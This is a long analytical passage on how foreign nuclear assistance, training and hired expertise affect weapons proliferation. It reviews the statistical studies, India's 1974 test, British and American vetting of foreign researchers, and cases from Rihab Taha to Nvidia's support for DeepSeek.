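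Political scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from this history, partly because they count different kinds of help. Fuhrmann concludes that even training nuclear scientists makes weapons more likely to spread. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds no clear link between nuclear power and weapons.

### Starting, succeeding and succeeding sooner

Help might persuade a government to start a weapons programme, allow an existing programme to succeed, or make it succeed sooner. Miller uses a coding in which a state has started once, for example, its cabinet decides to build a weapon or it develops technology that has no other use. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, dates success from the first nuclear explosion or, if there was no immediate test, from the first deliverable weapon.

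Miller describes three ways in which a civil programme is supposed to contribute to a weapons programme. Trained staff and reactors make a weapon cheaper, which could tempt a government to start and also help it to finish. A large civil nuclear establishment may lobby for a weapons programme to gain money or prestige, which affects only the decision to start. A civil programme can also give a government that has already decided to build a weapon an excuse to buy sensitive equipment.

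Time saved is the hardest outcome to study. By Kroenig's dates, China had a weapon six years after its first sensitive foreign help, Israel after eight and Pakistan after sixteen, but nobody can observe how long each would have taken alone. Assistance can also slow a programme down, as Montgomery argues in the chapter *Stop Helping Me* (2013). Pakistan's trouble with the Urenco centrifuge plans is one example.

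### Plants, materials and bomb designs

Kroenig studied the most dangerous kind of help, which he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. The term covers helping to design or build a weapon, supplying significant quantities of weapons-grade material, and helping with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel (reprocessing). It excludes reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1958 and 1997. Three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, were among the nine countries that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000. North Korea, another recipient, tested its first device in 2006.

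He then estimated how much the assistance changed a country's hazard, which is roughly its chance of getting the bomb in a given year if it doesn't already have it. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade, the hazard was about eight times as high for countries that received assistance as for those that didn't. Among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, it was about four times as high. The second figure is more useful for assessing a recipient already known to be seeking the bomb. Both estimates are imprecise, since the standard errors he reports imply 95 per cent ranges of roughly 2 to 28 and 1.1 to 17.

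The uplift from a multiplier of eight depends on the starting chance. If a country has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the bomb each year, multiplying that chance by eight raises its total over twenty years from about 2 per cent to about 15 per cent. For a country that starts at 0.01 per cent a year, the same multiplier raises the total from 0.2 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

The result also depends on very few countries. It remained statistically significant when Kroenig removed just one of China, Israel or Pakistan from the data, but not when he removed any two. He reports this in a note and finds it unsurprising, since removing two leaves only one recipient that got the bomb.

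Much of this help was barely indirect, because a reprocessing plant produces the material for a weapon. But suppliers also provided training and staff along with the plants. France trained Israeli scientists and let Israelis observe its nuclear tests, and Chinese technicians stayed at Pakistan's enrichment plant until it was fully working. Montgomery argued in 2005 that recipients without tacit knowledge would still struggle. Kroenig replies that the supplier's staff can provide that knowledge. This is plausible, but every recipient on his list had help with a plant, so his data, unlike the Chinese steel data, can't show what the staff added.

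Kroenig's measure also records only whether a country received help, so Japan, which had French help with reprocessing, counts the same as Libya, which received a bomb design from Pakistan. Egypt is on the list for French reprocessing help in 1980, yet Kroenig's case studies also use it as an example of a country that repeatedly failed to find a supplier. Both descriptions may be defensible if the French help was minor, but in the statistics it counts as much as any other country's help.

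### Training, agreements and research reactors

The agreements Fuhrmann studies cover the ordinary civil help that Kroenig leaves out. He finds that countries receiving this help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in them, especially if they faced security threats. He says research reactors and training are among the kinds of help that raise the risk, and concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance doesn't exist.

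However, an agreement is a poor measure of what anyone learned. It may have led to hundreds of fellowships or to none. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Luxembourg and New Zealand, signed agreements related to nuclear power but had not begun to build a power reactor by 2003. If such empty agreements were distributed at random, they would probably make any real effect look smaller. But if governments interested in weapons signed more agreements of every kind, the number of agreements would partly reflect that interest, and the effect of the help would look too large.

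Kroenig also tested whether countries that had ever received foreign help to build a research or power reactor were more likely to get the bomb. They were, if anything, less likely to, and the difference was statistically significant in some versions of the analysis. He suggests that the Non-Proliferation Treaty may be working as intended, with states giving up weapons in return for civil help. Fuhrmann reaches the opposite conclusion about reactors, but his test distinguishes countries by the number of their agreements, while Kroenig's treats a country with one small research reactor the same as a country with dozens of nuclear projects.

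Kroenig was one of four critics who replied to Fuhrmann in *International Security* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). Their disagreement matters particularly for training, because a government can be fairly generous with ordinary courses if Kroenig is right that the danger lies in a few kinds of plant, material and design. On Fuhrmann's view, it can't treat any course as harmless merely because the subject is civil.

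A third source of help is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose technical cooperation programme mainly serves developing countries. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow extended the research to this programme, according to Gartzke and Kroenig's introduction to a 2014 collection of studies. Miller reports that Brown and Kaplow linked technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, to a greater likelihood of proliferation. The subject of the aid therefore seems to matter even when the aid comes from an international agency with a mandate for peaceful use.

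### Power reactors

Miller asked more narrowly whether countries that operate or build power reactors are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. His main data start in 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid, and end in 2000. For each country in each year, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year.

The annual chance of starting was 0.17 per cent for countries with a working reactor and 0.25 per cent for those without. When he also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed, with 0.51 per cent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 per cent for those without. The whole data set has only fifteen starts, and given the size of each group, the 0.17 per cent represents one of them and the 0.51 per cent represents four. Two more starts in countries with working reactors would have tripled the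 first figure, making it twice the rate for countries without them.

Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and also better able to build a bomb. After Miller allowed for this, the odds of starting a weapons program were 1.4 times as high for countries with a reactor built or under construction, but he could not distinguish this from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of nuclear power was negative.

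The record also shows no clear link between having a nuclear energy programme and succeeding in building a weapon. Of 17 weapons programmes since 1954, four of the nine in countries with an energy programme produced a weapon, as did three of the eight in countries without one. North Korea is hard to classify because an international consortium briefly began building a power reactor there. Counting it as a country with an energy programme changes the figures to five of ten and two of seven.

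Miller accepts that such rare events make an effect hard to detect, but argues that the strong link many experts assumed would still have produced large positive estimates. That is a fair answer to the claim that power reactors usually lead to weapons, but these data are too thin to confirm or rule out a moderate effect.

| Study | Help counted | Outcome | Result for recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
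| Kroenig | Weapon designs and materials; enrichment and reprocessing plants | Getting a weapon | Hazard about 8 times as high; about 4 times among states with a programme |
| Fuhrmann | Civil cooperation agreements | Starting; getting a weapon | Both more likely, especially under threat |
| Brown and Kaplow | Technical aid from the international agency | Proliferation | More likely after aid on the fuel cycle |
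| Miller | Power reactors, working or under construction | Starting; getting a weapon | No clear difference |

### Skill and restraint

Miller accepts that nuclear power raises a country's technical ability to build weapons, but argues that it also brings scrutiny and dependence, which make that ability harder to use.

To test the first part, he compared 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of cases when the country had an energy programme and in 52 per cent when it did not. Their assessments of countries with energy programmes weren't more accurate overall, because they overestimated those countries' weapons programmes far more often. Governments choose which assessments to declassify, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Countries with energy programmes were more than three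 times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year.

Dependence on foreign nuclear fuel can give the supplier leverage, as it did in Taiwan. In 1977, Taiwanese officials discussed how to respond to American pressure over their nuclear programme. Most said that Taiwan had to accept the demands because it expected to get half its electricity from nuclear plants and the United States controlled the fuel. American threats to withdraw military and economic support also contributed to Taiwan's decision to give up its weapons programme.

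This limits how far Miller's result applies to training courses. A supplier can threaten for decades to withhold fuel and parts from a power station, but it has no such leverage over a trained engineer. Miller suggests that the restraints may be much stronger for energy programmes than for the wider range of activities in Fuhrmann's agreements, which would help explain why the two studies differ. Training could therefore provide some of the technical gain of a reactor project with little of the restraint.

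### Who asks, and whom suppliers choose

All these comparisons share a weakness, because neither the countries that receive help nor the help they get is chosen at random. Some governments want civil assistance because they already want a weapon. Sweden designed its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, with plutonium as a by-product of generating electricity. Anyone who saw only the dates would conclude that the civil work led to the interest in weapons.

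Weapons programmes also often began before energy programmes. Miller lists five countries where the energy programme came first (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) and five others, including France and South Korea, where work on power reactors began after the weapons programme. The first list is doubtful, because Iran had suspended work on its reactor when it began to seek weapons, and scholars dispute whether Argentina ever intended to build weapons. Miller measures weapons programmes a year later than reactors, which removes the most obvious cases of reverse causation but not those where a government planned both from the start.

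Suppliers also choose whom to help for strategic reasons. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that they direct civil nuclear cooperation to their allies and to the enemies of their enemies. *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) reaches a similar conclusion about sensitive nuclear assistance. The Soviet Union lent China parts for enrichment and reprocessing plants after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. But a country that a nuclear power might attack has its own reason to want the bomb. If suppliers favour such countries, a simple comparison of countries with and without assistance will count some of the threat's effect as an effect of the assistance.

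Refusals create the opposite error. If suppliers turn away the most worrying applicants, outcomes among the remaining recipients will make assistance look safer than it is. In the 1970s, for example, the United States tried to stop or restrict exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Kroenig adjusted for measurable differences by matching recipients with countries that had no sensitive help but were similar in wealth, rivalry, alliances and other factors. He estimated that the hazard was nearly 13 times as high for recipients, though the 95 per cent range implied by his standard error runs from less than 2 to nearly 100. Matching can't adjust for a leader's private intentions, which are probably the most important difference. Unlike in the Chinese steel study, accidents didn't decide which countries received reactors.

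### India's route to the 1974 test

The path from civil nuclear assistance to a nuclear explosion is easiest to follow in India. Homi Bhabha, who led the programme, took a doctorate in nuclear physics at Cambridge in 1935 and proposed an Indian nuclear research institute in 1944, according to Weiss in *India and the NPT*. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* records that India reached a cooperation agreement with France in 1951 and began work on a first reactor at Trombay, near Mumbai, in 1955.

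Canada then provided a larger research reactor, CIRUS, which the Simons Centre's *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2016) dates to 1956. The United States sold India the heavy water the reactor needed. Both transfers were part of Atoms for Peace, the programme that offered civil nuclear technology in exchange for promises of peaceful use. India opened a reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1964, according to *Nuclear Weapons India Nuclear Forces*. India used plutonium from CIRUS in the device it exploded in May 1974, which it described as a peaceful nuclear explosive.

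India's intentions at the time of the transfers are in dispute. Weiss has no doubt that Bhabha was interested in weapons from the beginning. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw little evidence that India wanted a weapons programme in the 1950s. If Weiss is right, India sought civil help at least partly with a weapon in mind. Cirincione's view fits better with Fuhrmann's argument that civil help tempts countries to pursue weapons. Both views could be true, since Bhabha may have wanted weapons when others in the government did not.

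The three main studies also classify India differently. Kroenig doesn't count it as a recipient of sensitive assistance, because reactors and scientific exchanges fall outside his definition. Miller counts it as a country that had a nuclear energy programme when it got the bomb, but his measure covers power reactors, and India's plutonium came from a research reactor. Only Fuhrmann, who studies civil nuclear cooperation agreements, treats the kind of help India received as a possible cause of proliferation. Findings about the effects of sensitive assistance or power reactors therefore leave India's route to the bomb largely untested.

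A civil research reactor supplied the material for India's nuclear explosion, but this does not prove that India would have failed without Canada. The earlier French agreement suggests that India had other possible suppliers, although nobody has shown that France would have provided an equivalent reactor on the same terms. The eighteen years between CIRUS and the test are not a measure of technical difficulty, because the government also had to decide to build and explode a device.

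The role of foreign training is even less certain. India needed chemists and engineers who could separate plutonium, and specialised training would probably have mattered most at its reprocessing plant. An assessor estimating that contribution would have to know who designed and ran the plant, where they had learned the work and whether Indian colleagues could have done it without them. Bhabha's Cambridge doctorate shows that foreign education helped to create the institution, but it was too general and too early to be much evidence of how foreign training contributed to the bomb.

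Suppliers tightened their terms after India's test. NTI's *US Nuclear Cooperation Nonproliferation Reforms or Devil You Know* attributes the founding of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975 and the American Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 largely to the explosion. From 1978 the United States required recipients to accept international safeguards, including inspections, at all their nuclear facilities, and the suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992. A modern reactor sale under those rules carries less risk than the CIRUS transfer did, so an assessor shouldn't apply the Indian experience to it without adjustment. Miller found no significant effect of energy programmes when he looked only at the years after 1968, but that sample is smaller still.

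### Using the record in an assessment

The evidence is good enough to justify treating help with enrichment, reprocessing and weapon design separately from other assistance. Kroenig's estimate is imprecise, but his evidence is consistent with the technical fact that weapons-grade material is the hardest thing for most programmes to obtain. Part 810 makes a similar distinction by excluding sensitive nuclear technology from its standing permission. To apply this distinction to a course, an assessor needs to look at the syllabus and the laboratory work. Fellowships in reactor safety and plutonium chemistry may come under the same cooperation agreement, so the agreement's title isn't enough to tell them apart.

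For ordinary civil training, the recipient's situation deserves more weight than the average effect in any of these studies. Fuhrmann finds a stronger link where countries face security threats, but those countries also have more reason to seek training for weapons. Diversion is more likely under either explanation, so the difference often doesn't matter when deciding on a request. It does matter when estimating uplift, because a determined government may get the training elsewhere.

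In Miller's data, fifteen weapons programmes began in about 6,200 country-years, or roughly one for every 400 years in which a country could have started one. An assessor who knows nothing else about a country could start from that rate and raise it for a serious rivalry or an advanced industrial base. The assessor should not apply any of the multipliers directly to a single course, because they describe reactors, plants or whole national relationships. A two-week course might be a hundredth of one of those or, if it supplies the missing skill, the most valuable part.

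The technical gain and the political restraint also need separate entries. For a power station, the assessor can count inspections and dependence on imported fuel as reasons the recipient may not use what it learns, provided that someone is willing to cut off the fuel. The United States imposed sanctions on both India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then later waived them for other strategic reasons. For a fellowship, the restraint is usually close to zero unless the supplier stays in contact.

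Assessors should also consider what a government would do if it were refused assistance. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq and thought that a weapons capability by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Iraq instead pursued enrichment, largely in secret, and was probably a few years from a basic weapon when the 1991 war stopped it. Kemp's argument about simple centrifuges suggests that other countries could do the same. If refusing a civil project would push a government towards a secret programme, the assessor should compare the project with that programme, which inspectors would be less likely to find.

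## Students, research partners and hired trainers

A supplier can't take back a skill it has taught, so an assessor deciding on a student or researcher from abroad has to consider the person as well as the subject. The assessor should look at who is paying for the course, what the student can already do and where they will probably work afterwards.

Unlike students, who travel to learn, hired trainers come to the programme that needs them. A student is limited to what the university offers, but an employer can hire an expert whose experience fits the gap in its programme and keep asking questions until the work succeeds.

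### Britain's check before arrival

Britain vets many foreign postgraduates and researchers through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), run by the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO). A certificate became compulsory for certain postgraduate courses on 30 November 2007, according to *The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* (2011), government guidance since withdrawn. The scheme originally covered weapons of mass destruction, and its privacy notice (FCDO 2020, updated March 2026) now also lists advanced conventional military technology. The government extended the scheme from students to researchers in 2021.

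Under the current rules in FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*, applicants list their previous studies, jobs and published papers, explain any gaps in employment, and name their financial sponsor and two referees. They also describe the course or project and name its supervisor. Students need a new certificate if their main supervisor or the content of their course changes. This rule is sensible because a different supervisor may teach quite different skills under the same course title.

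If the laboratory in the machine-tool example were in Britain and the visiting engineer's country were not exempt, she would need an ATAS certificate before she started. Her application would name the turbine company and describe the research on heat distortion. An official with intelligence about the company could refuse her even if no control list covered the method. ATAS therefore partly makes up for Britain's lack of a general deemed-export rule.

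The exemptions depend on passports and visas. Citizens of 38 countries, including all EU members, the United States, Japan and Singapore, need no certificate, and neither do dual nationals who travel on one of those passports. A researcher with a Global Talent visa, which Britain gives to leaders in their field, can take a research job without a certificate. These rules save officials much work, but they have little to do with how much a particular person could learn.

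The Foreign Office minister Seema Malhotra told MPs that applications had risen from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026). The FCDO rejected about 3 per cent in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Serious failings’ in UK security checks on researchers* (2026), which would be roughly 1,000 people. The government doesn't publish a breakdown by country. The Information Commissioner allowed it to withhold details of refusals on national security grounds, in a decision summarised on ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011). The government gave the same reason in a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament about applicants from China. A breakdown could help a weapons programme work out how often its applicants are approved, but without one, outsiders can't judge whether officials refuse the right people.

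Even a good check would refuse many harmless applicants. Suppose that seven of 35,000 applicants, or one in 5,000, will later work on a weapons programme. If officials refuse six of the seven and 3 per cent of everyone else, they turn away about 1,056 people to stop six. That could be worthwhile if one of the six would have supplied a missing skill. But on these invented assumptions, one could infer very little from a refusal about whether a particular applicant had a weapons purpose.

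### American licences and UN limits

American deemed-export review starts from a list of technologies and then considers the foreign person's country. That country is the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, according to *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general's office. Someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen would therefore count as Canadian.

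The American approach is more precise than the British one. An American university can keep a student away from one listed process and continue the rest of the training, whereas the FCDO has to approve or refuse the whole placement. But the American controls can miss a year of valuable practice if none of the methods is listed. Stewart found other states reluctant to adopt deemed-export controls, partly because of the paperwork. Australia has since introduced its own version, with criminal penalties from March 2025.

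When BIS introduced new controls on advanced computing and chipmaking technology in October 2022, it excluded deemed exports from those licence requirements, so companies could release that technology to Chinese nationals working in the United States. BIS and the other agencies judged that the security benefits of foreign talent outweighed the risk of employees unlawfully passing the technology to China.

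Scott did not dispute that decision, but he objected that BIS relied on companies' internal controls and had no programme for testing them. BIS argued that companies already had good reasons to protect their technology. In August 2024 it agreed with his recommendation to do more and said it planned further outreach. Outreach can help companies understand the rules, but BIS would still not know whether they followed them.

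The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* gives a total of about 30,500 licence applications processed in 2025, with an average wait of 62 days. This total covers goods as well as technology, so it can't be compared with the British refusal rate.

The UN Security Council has singled out the nationals of two countries, one of which is North Korea. In 2009 it asked states to prevent specialised teaching of North Koreans that could contribute to their country's nuclear or missile work, and in 2016 it made this mandatory for all states. It named subjects including nuclear engineering, aerospace engineering and advanced computer simulation, and later that year added others, including advanced materials science. The obligation remains, although the UN panel that monitored the sanctions closed in April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal.

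In 2006 the Council called on states to prevent similar teaching of Iranians. It lifted that measure in January 2016 under the nuclear deal with Iran, but the measure returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's "snapback" procedure. Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the old resolutions are back in force, so a Russian university may not recognise any UN limit on a course that a British university has to check.

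### J. Reece Roth and the drone project

John Reece Roth, an emeritus professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, went to prison over work that he regarded as basic or public. According to Stewart, the US Air Force gave a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a contract worth about $750,000 in April 2005 to develop plasma actuators for drones. These devices control airflow over a surface by ionising some of the air. Roth, who owned part of the company, received a subcontract to do some of the research at the university.

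The subcontract stated that export controls applied, but Roth insisted on using Xin Dai, a Chinese doctoral student who had worked under him since 2002. Daniel Sherman, the company's co-founder and a former student of Roth's, tried to divide the work so that Dai did the basic research and an American student did the sensitive applied part. The two students soon began to share their results, with support from both Roth and Sherman. The case also covered an Iranian student's access to the project.

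Roth took project documents on a lecture tour of China despite repeated warnings. When he returned in May 2006, customs agents at Detroit airport copied one of Dai's reports from his luggage. The FBI later found a draft paper that Dai had emailed to Roth in China through a Chinese professor. In July 2009 a judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison. Sherman, who pleaded guilty and gave evidence for the prosecution, received 14 months. Prosecutors did not charge the university, which had reported Roth's violations.

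An assessor could have known almost everything relevant to the licensing decision before Dai joined the project. The contract named the Air Force as the customer and drones as the use, and the university knew Dai's nationality. The attempt to divide the work shows that Sherman understood the problem too, and how hard it is to restrict what one student learns from another in the same group.

The uplift is harder to estimate. Several countries were already researching plasma actuators, so Roth's lectures may have added little to what Chinese specialists knew. Dai had also spent more than two years learning from Roth before the Air Force contract began. Keeping him off the project would have kept the drone results from him, but he would still have had the practical skills he had already learned. He also contributed to the work, writing some of the reports that investigators found.

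### Rihab Taha and the tobacco plants

Rihab Taha's application would have looked much less worrying. She came to the University of East Anglia with an Iraqi degree and earned a doctorate on diseases of tobacco plants. Stewart reports that she worked hard but did not particularly impress her teachers, and that her research would not have been directly applicable to weapons. After returning to Iraq in 1984, she quickly took charge of a biological weapons operation with 150 staff at Salman Pak, near Baghdad.

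Iraq closed a small biological weapons project in 1978 and resumed the work only around 1985, so an assessor in 1980 would probably have found no active programme to connect her with. Stewart describes ATAS as a check for existing links to weapons programmes and leaves open whether it would have stopped her. It probably would not have, unless officials had information about her sponsor or intended job that has never become public.

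Iraq sent hundreds of scientists and engineers to the West during this period to acquire particular knowledge. An official considering one plant scientist's application could not have seen that, but a record of all the students with the same sponsor might have shown which skills Iraq was collecting. Such a record would have justified closer questions about what the students would do when they went home, even if it could not identify the future weapons scientist.

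Taha's training still helped. She understood laboratory work and knew how to buy anthrax from foreign specimen collections. One collection in the United States sent Iraq 27 specimens. Denying her the doctorate might have made little difference, since another biologist could have learned to place the orders, but withholding the specimens would probably have caused Iraq more trouble.

The two cases are hard to assess for opposite reasons. Dai's project had an obvious military use, but nobody could say what he would do with his knowledge. Taha's case is more alarming because of her later career, but the course was among the least specific help Iraq could have received.

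### The case for broad restrictions

The best argument for restricting everyone from a certain country or institution is that individual checks will miss people like Taha who have no weapons connection yet. The United States imposed such a restriction in 2020, when a presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that supported China's "military-civil fusion" strategy of using civilian technology to strengthen the armed forces.

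Supporters can cite extensive research ties. In September 2025 the Republican majority on a US House committee counted about 1,400 papers from the previous two years that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations connected to China's defence research or industry.

These figures show many opportunities for transfer, but they don't measure uplift. Anyone can read a published paper, so a partner gains an advantage mainly from what it learns while doing the work. The partner may also teach more than it learns. Stewart examined British university research with BAMTRI, a Chinese aerospace institute with reported links to Iran's missile programme. The projects included welding light alloys for aircraft and joining the single-crystal alloys used in turbine blades. In another project, BAMTRI would make 3D-printed parts in what the project description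 called world-leading facilities, and the researchers would assess the parts' strength.

The projects Stewart could rate fell between levels 1 and 4 on the technology readiness scale. He thought the risk of leakage to an undesirable user was real but small, and recommended vetting the staff, visiting the partner's sites and checking whether the laboratory equipment had prohibited uses. An assessor would learn more from those measures than from a count of joint papers.

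### Lost talent and scientists trained at home

The host country also loses researchers because of restrictions. Times Higher Education's *PhD students ‘shunning UK over tardy security checks’* (2023) describes a survey by the Russell Group, an association of research universities. Student applications under ATAS took 53 working days on average, and some candidates went to other countries instead. The service has apparently improved since. Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) records 33,945 applications between 1 January and 13 November 2025, of which 670 (about 2 per cent) took longer than 30 working days.

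Delays can matter more than the average shows. Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who called the 2026 debate, said that a tenth of the students at the University of St Andrews who needed ATAS clearance had their start dates affected, and that companies had withdrawn from university projects because they could not wait. Even a check finished on time can make a student late if the university makes its offer in the summer, and difficult cases may be concentrated in certain subjects.

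Rules based on nationality can also be discriminatory. After the UN's 2006 resolution on Iran, the Netherlands closed certain courses and nuclear sites to Iranians. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that this was unlawful because the government had not justified treating people differently on nationality alone. In a study published in 2023, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities. Of the respondents, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond, but even if far fewer left, China would gain some of the experience that the restrictions were meant to protect.

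China can also train its own specialists. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. More than half had never studied or worked abroad. The others may have learned something useful overseas, but the finding suggests that closing foreign universities to Chinese students would delay such a company less than it would have in the 1980s.

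A broad restriction therefore makes the most sense for a country that has an active weapons programme and few good teachers of its own. The UN has judged that North Korea meets at least the first condition. For China, the better evidence supports refusing people from particular military laboratories and limiting access to particular skills. A ban on most Chinese students would turn away far more talent, and many of those excluded could learn the same subject at home.

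### Western pilots in China

Former military staff can offer experience that no university teaches. In October 2022 the British Ministry of Defence warned that China had recruited up to 30 former British military pilots to train its forces, reportedly with packages worth as much as £237,500. Some were reportedly recruited through the Test Flying Academy of South Africa, a private company, which denied that its instructors had taught anything classified. In June 2023 BIS restricted exports to the academy, saying it had used Western and NATO sources to train Chinese military pilots.

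Even if the company is right about classification, the training could have been valuable. A Chinese squadron has aircraft and qualified pilots, but it may lack people who know how a British crew would respond to an attack. Without using any secret documents, a former pilot can play the opponent in an exercise, then explain which Chinese manoeuvre would have failed and why.

The value of a pilot's instruction depends partly on when the pilot last served. British officials said that the recruits had flown aircraft including the Jaguar, which the Royal Air Force retired in 2007, and the Typhoon, which it still flies. They did not believe that China had recruited any F-35 pilots. A Jaguar pilot might teach sound flying and general tactics, while someone who had recently left a Typhoon squadron could describe how Britain fights now. An assessor would need to know which kind of pilot taught the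 course, and can't learn that from the total of 30.

American prosecutors accuse Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot who became an Australian citizen, of teaching Chinese pilots a narrower skill, landing on aircraft carriers. They say he did this between about 2010 and 2012, partly through the South African academy. China commissioned its first carrier in September 2012. If the accusation is true, he trained them just when China needed carrier pilots and had almost nobody with experience to teach them. Duggan denies wrongdoing and has challenged Australia's December 2024 decision to extradite him.

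Australia changed its law in 2024 so that prosecutors no longer have to show that a trainer revealed a secret. Under the *Safeguarding Australia's Military Secrets Act*, many former defence staff need permission to work for a foreign military or government. Other Australians need permission to train these organisations in military tactics or the use of listed military technology. The government exempts work for certain partners, including Britain and the United States. The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison.

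This fits the pilot cases better than a rule about documents, because the trainer must describe the job to the government before it begins. But because it covers former staff so broadly, someone whose military experience has little to do with the new job may have to apply, and could lose the work if the wait is long.

### The hackers who changed employers

Hired experts can also lose legal permission for their work while continuing to do much the same thing. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke had all served in the American military or intelligence agencies. They first worked for the United Arab Emirates through an American company that had US government approval to provide cyber services. Around the beginning of 2016 they moved to an Emirati company, which offered them higher pay, and continued the work without the licence they needed.

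According to the US Justice Department, their team helped build and operate systems that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything. When a software update made the first system less effective, they developed a second. With the team on its staff, the company could change the tool whenever a phone maker fixed a vulnerability, whereas buying a hacking tool would have left the Emirates dependent on its supplier for such repairs.

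In September 2021, the three men settled, agreeing to pay nearly $1.7 million and accept limits on their future work. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied. As with Loral, the settlement does not measure uplift. The Emirates might have bought some of the same access from other companies, which were selling phone-hacking tools to governments at the time. It would have been harder to replace a group of people who had recently worked in American intelligence, already knew the customer and stayed for almost four years.

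### Russian instructors for Chinese paratroopers

In 2025 Oleksandr Danylyuk and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, compared the value of equipment and training in one deal. They studied about 800 pages of leaked Russian documents on a plan to equip and train a Chinese airborne battalion. Russia would supply 37 light armoured vehicles, 11 self-propelled anti-tank guns, 11 armoured personnel carriers and several command vehicles, all designed to be dropped by parachute.

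The training would start with individual crews in Russia. Russian instructors would then go to China and train the whole battalion in landing, moving and controlling its fire. The order matters because a driver can learn to operate a vehicle on a simulator, but a commander can learn to gather a scattered battalion only by practicing with a real one.

Danylyuk and Watling judge that the training and command procedures are probably worth more to China than the vehicles. China already makes airborne vehicles, but its paratroopers have no recent combat experience. Russia's experience includes costly failures. In February 2022, its airborne troops reached Hostomel airfield near Kyiv but could not open it in time for the expected reinforcements. An instructor who knows why that operation failed could help China avoid some of the mistakes, but might also pass on the habits that caused them.

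Danylyuk and Watling consider the documents genuine but accept that someone may have altered or left out parts. The documents come from the Russian side and don't prove that China paid for the equipment or received it. Danylyuk has suggested that Russian help could advance China's airborne programme by 10 to 15 years. That estimate covers the vehicles and the training together, so it can't be used to measure the effect of either alone.

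### What makes a teacher valuable

Four features explain most of the difference in uplift between these cases. The entries for the Russian deal describe the plan in the documents, and those for the pilots depend on what each pilot taught.

| Case | Specific to the military task? | Practice | Teacher's experience | Lasting contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai in Roth's laboratory | Yes, from 2005 | Daily research | Current research | Several years |
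| Taha in Britain | No | Laboratory work on plants | Current, but in another field | No known role in her later work |
| Pilots in China | Yes, if they taught Western tactics | Greatest in flying exercises | From current to long out of date | For the length of the contract |
| Intelligence staff in the Emirates | Yes | Live operations | Recent | Almost four years |
| Russian instructors | Yes | Crew and battalion exercises | Current war | Through both stages of training |

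Whether the training covers the specific skill the learner lacks deserves the most weight, because years of practice in the wrong skill won't remove a bottleneck. If the training does cover that skill, practice shows whether the learner can do the work without help, and lasting contact gives them someone to ask when the work fails. A teacher's recent experience matters most where methods change quickly. A hacker's knowledge of one phone can lose its value with the next update, but welding changes slowly enough that someone who retired ten years ago may still be an excellent teacher.

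An assessor can find most of this in an ordinary contract or research proposal by checking the syllabus, the hours of supervised work, the teacher's last relevant job and any promise of later advice. For a student, these details are usually easier to establish than future intentions, but the assessor should not use them to guess those intentions. Taha would have scored low on nearly every feature and still went on to run a weapons laboratory. The assessor should therefore estimate the chance of diversion separately, based on the sponsor, the likely employer and what other students from the same programme have done since.

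## Engineering support for chip makers and AI developers

Makers of advanced equipment routinely send engineers to help customers use it more effectively. These engineers stay on the supplier's payroll, unlike the pilots and hackers who changed employers, and their help is often included in the sale. It can be worth as much as extra equipment, because a company that runs 2,000 chips badly may get no more from them than a rival gets from 1,000.

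### The accusation against Nvidia

On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to the commerce secretary about Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. He said Nvidia's records showed that its staff had helped the Chinese company DeepSeek train AI models much more efficiently. DeepSeek had used the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China with slower connections than its H100. Moolenaar argued that Nvidia's help had undermined American export controls, and that the Chinese military now used DeepSeek's models.

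The documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to a Reuters story in The Standard. Nvidia had sold the H800 in China before the United States put the chip under export controls in 2023. Moolenaar does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law.

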